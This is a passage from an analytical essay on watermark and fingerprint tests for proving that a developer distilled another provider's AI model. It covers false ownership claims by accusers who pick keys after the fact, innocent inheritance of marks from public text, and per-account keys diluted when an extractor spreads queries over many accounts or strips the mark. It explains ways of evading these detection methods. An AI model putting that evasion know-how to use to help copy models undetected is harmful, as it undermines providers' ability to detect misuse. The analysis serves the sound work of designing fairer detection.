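A dishonest provider that can choose how to run an ownership test can make a false claim without forging anything. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, point out that most ownership tests guard against cheating by suspects but not by accusers. In many of these tests, the accuser supplies the inputs given to the suspect's model. Some inputs mislead independently trained models in the same way, so an accuser who submits them can appear to prove ownership of a model that nobody copied. They argue that preventing such claims is as hard as preventing inputs that mislead many models, which is an old and unsolved problem.

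*FIT-Print* (2025) extends the argument to fingerprints, which identify a model by its natural behaviour instead of an added mark. A developer who registers a fingerprint that many models share can claim ownership of any model that somebody else registers later. To prevent this, the paper proposes a more specific kind of fingerprint.

With text watermarks, an accuser can cheat by choosing the key after collecting the suspect's replies. In the basin test, one of the 1,000 keys always ranks first, so an accuser who declares that key to be the real one will get a p-value of 0.001 against any model. In the token test, trying a million keys would typically produce a p-value of about one in a million.

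A provider can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of its key before it marks any text, much as DAWN's provider registers its marks in a dated public record. The hash does not reveal the key, but it lets a judge confirm later that the provider has not changed the key. Publishing the hash does not stop a provider from choosing a key that flags too many innocent models, as Chang and colleagues' worst keys did. A fair judge would therefore also test the registered key on models that could not have learned from the provider's text.

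The judge needs the secret key to check for the watermark, and anyone who obtains the key can forge or remove the mark. Providers therefore have a reason to let very few people check their accusations.

### Marked text on the open web

An honest test with a reliable key can still point to a developer who never queried the teacher. The argument has four premises:

1. The provider marks every customer's text with the same key.
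2. Some customers publish the text on websites, in public code or in shared datasets.
3. Other developers collect training text from these places and, without the key, cannot tell which passages carry the mark.
4. A student trained on enough marked text inherits the mark, whoever collected it.

If all four premises are true, a positive test shows that the provider's text reached the student, but not that the student's developer took it from the API. The first fits Claude, whose watermark contains nothing about the user. The second and third are hard to dispute, although nobody knows how much marked text is in circulation.

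Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025), in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, provide evidence for the fourth. In federated learning, many parties train copies of a model on their own data, and a central server combines the changes without seeing the data. They simulated 30 parties, two of which used watermarked text. The server's model ended up marked even though the server never queried the watermarked model. For the largest model, with 410 million parameters, the p-value was 2 × 10⁻⁸ on web text and 5 × 10⁻²⁴ on a set of instructions and answers. For the smallest model, on web text, it was 0.17.

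Their test detects whether the model has trained on the marked data, and it was correctly positive in these cases. A provider would be wrong to conclude from this that the server's owner had extracted anything. The same experiments also show that such marks can be fragile. When the server tried to remove the watermark, the p-values for the larger models rose to between 0.2 and 0.6, with almost no loss of quality.

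Innocent exposure is a more plausible excuse for a developer who trained on public chatbot conversations than for one who trained on general web pages. In Huang, Shao and Baluta's simulation, 6.6 per cent of the data carried the mark, and the test used that data. Sander and colleagues needed roughly the same share to detect the mark when they lacked the right transcripts. A general collection of web pages probably contains much less text from any one provider, so it should rarely trigger their test, but nearly all the answers in a public dataset of chatbot conversations could carry the mark. More sensitive tests will make the excuse more plausible, since they will also detect smaller innocent exposures.

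A provider that keeps its answers could check a developer's claim that its model picked up the mark from public text. The provider would test the model separately on the answers it sent to suspicious accounts and on similar answers it sent to everyone else. A model that learned from public text should show the mark about equally in both groups. If the mark is much stronger in the suspicious accounts' answers, those answers probably reached the model. The test would not show who controlled the accounts, or whether the developer bought the conversations from someone else.

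### A key for every account

Giving each account its own key seems to solve this problem, because the mark would then identify the account that received the text. Innocent exposure would also look different, since public text from thousands of customers would carry thousands of different keys. The method works well against one careless extractor with one account. The provider would have to test every key, but this is feasible. With a million accounts, it needs a p-value of about 10⁻⁹ to keep the chance of any false match to 0.1 per cent, which takes an audit about four times as long as reaching a p-value of 0.001 with a single key.

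Giving each account its own key fails against an extractor with many accounts. Suppose a student trained on text with a single shared key would give a z of 20 in a long audit, which is overwhelming evidence. If m accounts with different keys instead supply equal shares of the same total amount of text, and the student inherits each mark in proportion to its share, each key gives a z of only 20/m. With 25 accounts that is 0.8, which is no evidence against any of them.

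If the provider knows which accounts belong together, it can add up their scores and divide by √m, where m is the number of accounts. This gives a z of 4 for 25 accounts (a p-value of about 0.00003) and 1 for 400 accounts, whereas a shared key would have given 20 in both cases. The z would fall less if the provider had kept the transcripts, because it could then test each answer with the key that marked it.

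Pan and colleagues observed this kind of dilution when they trained students on text from several teachers with randomly chosen green-list keys, keeping the total amount of text fixed. As the number of teachers grew, the watermark became harder to detect, while the student's MT-Bench score stayed about the same.

Instead of unrelated keys, the provider could give each account a code made of shared parts. Suppose each code has four bits, the watermark carries one bit in each of four kinds of context, and an extractor trains on equal amounts of text from accounts 1011 and 1101. The two codes agree on the first and last bits, so the student inherits a 1 in both places. They disagree on the middle bits, so those marks cancel. The provider reads 1??1, which also fits accounts 1001 and 1111, whose owners may be innocent. Longer codes reduce such coincidences, but if the extractor used hundreds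 of accounts, almost every bit would be mixed.

The codes would also reduce honest customers' privacy, since the provider could trace any text they published back to their account. If a reseller had sold their conversations, the evidence would point to the customers. A shared key can't identify the account, but it works however many accounts the extractor uses.

### From a test result to a penalty

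The terms of use that Pan and colleagues quote forbid this kind of training in different ways. OpenAI bars customers from using its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic bars its customers from using its services to build competing products, including by training models. Meta's terms for Llama 2 were broader and ruled out using the model's output to improve any other large language model.

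To show a breach of such terms, a provider has to establish that the developer, or someone acting for it, accepted them, and that the developer then trained on the answers. A watermark can support only the second point. The provider needs account data to show acceptance, and resellers and false identities make that data harder to interpret. A developer that downloaded a public dataset may not have accepted any terms.

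A government considering sanctions may not need to prove a breach of contract, but it needs to know who copied what. The American agencies' advisory of September 2026 was unreliable on this point. If each model had its own key, a watermark test could show which model's text had reached a student model. A few keys would dilute the mark far less than a million would. The test would also give allies and critics evidence they could check, if someone other than the accuser ran it.

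Public accusations require the least proof. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2026, although outsiders could verify little of the evidence. A watermark could not have provided verifiable evidence of the largest known extraction campaigns against Claude, because they took place before Claude had one.

Whether any of this deters extraction depends on how likely and how large the penalty is. Suppose that copying a model saves a developer $50 million, an audit has a 45 per cent chance of flagging the student model, and one flag in three leads to a penalty. The penalty would have to exceed about $330 million for copying to lose money on average. If the developer could weaken the mark until the chance of a flag was 5 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed $3 billion.
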